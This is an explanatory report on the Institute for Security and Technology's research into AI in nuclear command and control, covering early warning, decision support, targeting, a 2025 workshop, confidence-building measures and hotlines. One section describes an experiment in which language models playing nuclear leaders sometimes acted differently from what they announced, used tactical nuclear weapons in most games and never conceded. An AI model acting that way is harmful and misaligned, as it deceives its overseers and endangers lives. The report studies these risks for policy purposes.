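The February report mentions nuclear systems only in passing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that IST has studied AI "in the cyber domain and in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3)", and cite Mishra and Reiner's primer. They refer to past accidents in "aviation, nuclear power, and medical devices" and to the Cold War effort to anticipate "ballistic missile launches", and they cite "DEFCON for military readiness", the US alert scale, as a model for their warning levels. They call monitoring loss of control "essential to strategic stability", but do not explain why or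 discuss what a loss of control inside a nuclear system would look like.

Neither *Something Mysterious Is Happening* nor the post on Mythos Preview mentions nuclear systems. The September survey does, in questions about who should decide on nuclear use and what role AI should play in NC3.

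## What do IST's reports say about AI in nuclear command and control?

IST's nuclear specialists expect AI to spread through NC3. They think it could make a crisis safer or more dangerous, depending on what leaders use it for and how much they trust it. The views below come from the reports, not from Tkeshelashvili.

### How much AI is already there?

Computers have helped to run nuclear forces for decades. In their September 2025 primer, Mishra and Reiner explain that AI in NC3 is still mostly narrow, meaning that each program does one defined task. Early-warning systems, for example, use fixed rules to recognise a missile launch and then alert human operators. Planners have preferred programs whose reasoning they can predict and check. A newer tool, Pathfinder, combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors for NORAD, which used to keep such data in separate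 systems.

It is harder to tell how fast newer AI is arriving. In July 2025 Saltini, Mishra and Reiner judged it highly likely that the integration of cutting-edge AI was already under way. They noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were working with the US nuclear weapons establishment to test their models. That is weak evidence, because a laboratory can test a model on research problems without connecting it to any command system. They had stronger evidence from General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces. He had told Congress that AI would be "central" to modernising NC3. Scharre and Depp (2026), however, thought in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon was giving nuclear AI lower priority than uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, although work continued on protecting NC3 from cyberattack.

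Other countries may make different choices. In their 2023 report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Wehsener, Reddie, Walker and Reiner thought China was particularly likely to add AI to its early-warning systems, because its military has long feared an undetected attack. They expected Russia to use AI mainly to guarantee that it could retaliate. They had little evidence about France and Britain because both countries are secretive.

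### Strategic warning

AI would help warning officers sort the huge amount of data from satellites, radars and aircraft. Saltini and colleagues expect it to combine readings from different sensors, tell real warheads from decoys and spot changes in a rival's behaviour. By comparing what a rival's forces are doing with what they normally do, a program might also flag preparations for an attack before any launch.

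This could stabilize a crisis by exposing a false alarm sooner. Speed would also help, as long as leaders used the extra time to check the warning. Participants in the research for the 2023 report insisted that any AI in NC3 should give decision-makers more time to look for errors and deliberate deception.

Wehsener and colleagues warn that analysts and policymakers often see only a system's output and may not know what data it used or whether an opponent has tampered with that data. AI can also fail in conditions unlike those in its training, which is a serious weakness in nuclear command and control because nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack.

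AI could undermine the US rule that two independent kinds of sensor must confirm a threat. Suppose a satellite system and a radar system each give a false alarm on one day in a thousand. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on the same day about once in 2,700 years. But if one AI model interprets both sets of data, and a single flaw can make it misread both, it might falsely report a confirmed attack as often as once every three years. These invented figures illustrate why players in the exercise for the 2023 report were so worried about relying on one system that merges all the data.

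### Decision support

Software already calculates where incoming missiles will land and tracks which US forces are ready. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to also recommend courses of action within moments. A president with ten minutes to decide could understand the situation better and compare the likely results of several responses.

A technical expert in the 2023 exercise distinguished between using AI to suggest a hypothesis and using it to verify one. Officers look for more evidence if AI suggests that an attack may be coming, but they may stop looking if they treat its answer as verification.

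Automation bias makes the second use especially dangerous. But the players in this exercise, who acted as national security advisers during a crisis among four fictional countries, tended to distrust AI and had more confidence in human sources. Some were willing to test the AI systems during the crisis but were uncomfortable using them.

That result is not very reassuring, because the players included AI researchers who knew what to ask, and Wehsener and colleagues think decision-makers without that background might have behaved very differently. Distrust is also risky, since a leader might ignore an AI system that has correctly identified a false alarm. Some players said that officials learn how much to doubt human intelligence but have no comparable sense of how much to doubt an algorithm.

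Participants also discussed the danger of a "flash war", in which AI systems on opposing sides react to each other with results nobody intended. Automated trading has caused sudden stock market crashes in a similar way. A government that fears this may feel it has to decide faster, even if its own AI has given it more time.

### Adaptive targeting

Saltini and colleagues see targeting as a secondary but still vital use for AI. AI would take in new intelligence, rank the targets again and recommend changes to the plan, such as assigning a different submarine or bomber to a target. Officers would review the changes before anyone acted on them.

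The argument that this would steady a crisis is weaker than it is for the other two functions. Better information could help a president avoid striking targets that no longer matter. A government that trusts it can revise its plans later may also feel less pressure to fire at once. Players in the 2023 exercise were fairly comfortable with a hypothetical tool for reducing casualties but much more divided over one that estimated the risk of escalation. Some thought the second tool would be more useful if it offered ways to reduce that risk.

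Mishra and Reiner describe computer vision systems that monitor mobile launchers and nuclear submarines. If such tracking threatened a rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, it would revive the pressure on the rival to fire first. The rival could also misread the tracking, because many command systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a problem known as entanglement. A search for conventional missile launchers might look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

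Saltini and colleagues stress that the three functions feed information to one another. A false report of a launch would therefore change both the options on the president's screen and the order of the target list. The president might see three systems in agreement only because they all contained the same error.

### The April 2025 workshop

At its Washington workshop on 10 April 2025, IST asked more than 60 participants how new AI in NC3 might change strategic stability over five years. The participants included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Palantir, according to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025). The AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, gave opening remarks.

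Sylvia Mishra, Christian Steins, Philip Reiner and Doug Randall designed the exercise, which IST published as *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability*. They built four imaginary futures around two uncertainties: how much states would use AI in NC3, and what international rules would govern it.

| Future | AI in NC3 | International rules | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Widespread, but barred from recommending nuclear targets | A declaration by most nuclear-armed states | Leaders rely too much on AI in a crisis |
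| AI Arms Race | Widespread, including targeting | None | AI errors escalate before people can intervene |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Mostly limited to support work such as logistics | Shared restraint that is hard to verify | States drift into depending on AI |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in the US and China, aggressive in Russia, Pakistan and North Korea | Nothing enforceable | Cautious states feel pressure to catch up |

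Groups worked through 18 questions. The first nine were about the future itself. Participants had to describe it in a sentence, name eight to ten decisions or events that would bring it about by 2030, suggest guardrails, and consider how a state could gain military advantage while reducing risk. The next eight covered the three NC3 functions and what worried or excited participants most. For instance, they discussed the risk of false positives in strategic warning and whether people could keep control of escalation. The last question was what researchers most needed to find out.

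IST published three conclusions in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). Strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. Policymakers, the military and engineers urgently need war games that test AI decision support under stress. And no existing framework can credibly certify or verify AI in military systems, let alone in NC3. Reiner noticed that NC3 operators were reluctant to adopt powerful new tools because they doubted the quality of the data, but he still expected AI to gradually enter many parts of the system.

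An exercise like this collects expert judgement rather than measuring risk. The designers decided in advance which futures were stable, so the first conclusion partly reflects the material they gave the participants. IST itself cautions against treating the scenarios as fact. The workshop is valuable for identifying problems that people outside the system might have missed, such as operators' distrust of data.

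IST responded by setting up an executive committee and four working groups, with Mishra leading the initiative. The groups cover competition over AI, perspectives from different countries, the technology's likely development, and norms and governance. IST wants them to produce recommendations for the Pentagon, the governments of nuclear-armed states and AI companies. Cortino (2026) reported in *IST at STRATCOM* that, at STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in summer 2026, IST's nuclear team discussed "emerging findings" from the wider project.

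### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

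In 95 per cent of the games, at least one model used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. Full strategic nuclear attacks were rare. No model surrendered or made a concession, even when losing badly, though some reduced their level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a deadline but escalated sharply when a deadline was near.

The 95 per cent figure comes from 21 games under one set of rules and is not the probability that AI would start a nuclear war. The models acted as heads of state, a role that no government proposes to give them. They were also general-purpose chatbots, unlike most of the AI that Mishra and Reiner describe, and they may have responded as if the crisis were a game to win. Newer models might behave differently.

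The experiment is more relevant to decision support. If a language model drafts a president's options and tends to overlook concessions, the president may never see the choice that would end the crisis. Payne's results are a good reason to test models for this tendency before using them in NC3.

### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure is a step, short of a treaty, that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between states. Wehsener and colleagues focused on these measures because they saw considerable obstacles to full arms control for AI. They proposed four kinds, each ranging from something one official could do to an agreement among many states.

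| Kind of measure | A modest version | An ambitious version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on AI | An official rules out using AI to launch retaliation automatically | Nuclear-armed states sign an agreement limiting AI in NC3 |
| Safety standards | A state sets testing standards for its own nuclear systems | States agree on standards and accept inspections |
| Crisis communication | An ambassador messages a counterpart about an AI incident | US, Russian and Chinese leaders share a hotline |
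| Education and exchange | A government department trains its staff in AI | Officials and researchers from several countries meet regularly |

Limits on AI are most demanding for nuclear-armed states, which would have to give up a possible advantage without being sure that their rivals had done the same. These limits would be harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, because a state could change its software after an inspection.

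Common safety standards could benefit both sides, because each is safer if the other's warning system is reliable. A false alarm in Moscow could kill people in Washington. But exchanging testing methods could also help a rival build better weapons or reveal a system's weaknesses. Technical participants thought states could share benchmarks without giving away sensitive methods.

Education and exchange require less of states, which would need to let their officials and scientists talk to foreign counterparts and perhaps explain how they understand terms such as strategic stability. In 2023, however, Wehsener and colleagues found that Russia and China had largely avoided talks about how new technologies affect nuclear deterrence.

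The wider setting has since worsened. New START, the treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Even so, Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that states may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other nuclear or AI questions, partly because concern about AI safety has already created some momentum.

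### Can leaders still rely on hotlines?

IST has done the most follow-up work on crisis communication. The United States and the Soviet Union had no reliable direct line during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and built their first hotline afterward. In *Lost Signals*, Murphy (2026) asks whether leaders can still trust such links and recommends political and technical ways to improve them.

Hotlines need both technical safeguards and political commitments because they can fail in different ways. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Securing the Signal* describes technical threats, such as cyberattacks and deepfakes, and diplomatic ones, such as a government that refuses to answer or uses the line to make threats. Better authentication could help a president confirm that the voice on the line belongs to a foreign leader, but it could not make that leader answer. Governments would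 have to commit before a crisis to answering calls.

### Is a pledge of human control enough?

Scharre and Depp call the November 2024 US-China statement on human control a valuable first step but say much work remains. The current disagreement is over whether such a pledge is enough when AI shapes the information leaders see.

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, considers the principle necessary but insufficient. In Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he argues that states have no agreed definitions and no means of holding one another to account. He adds that an algorithm may give leaders a menu of options that leaves out more creative solutions. He wants a formal and ideally binding commitment to human control, and technical talks on automated "firebreaks" to block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants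 states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation so that leaders have more time, whatever AI they use. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), a feature published that November in the association's magazine, calls for agreements that turn the broad principle into operational safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) recommends that every nuclear-armed country review its systems with AI in mind.

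Cotton argued for using AI widely, to collect and process data, share information with allies and speed up human decisions. His promise of human control was broader than the US-China statement. Mishra and Reiner report that he said a person would remain in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision. On this view, officers would stand between the AI and the president, and better analysis would make everyone less likely to err. Agahi (2026) notes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that early warning is already partly automated and that AI could improve how officers process and verify information. Keeping AI out would not make the system safe either, since NORAD's false alarm of 1979 came from much simpler computers.

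Both sides want a human to decide, but they differ over how much protection the people in between can provide. An officer who can only read an AI system's summary cannot make the kind of direct check with sensor sites that exposed the 1979 error, and Cotton's promise alone does not provide a way to make one.

Kimball is therefore right that the pledge is not enough, but this is no reason to ban AI from NC3. Some uses would keep the protection that worked in 1979, such as having AI search for signs that an alarm is false while officers keep their own access to the original sensor data. Letting AI confirm an attack when nobody has time to check its answer would be much riskier.
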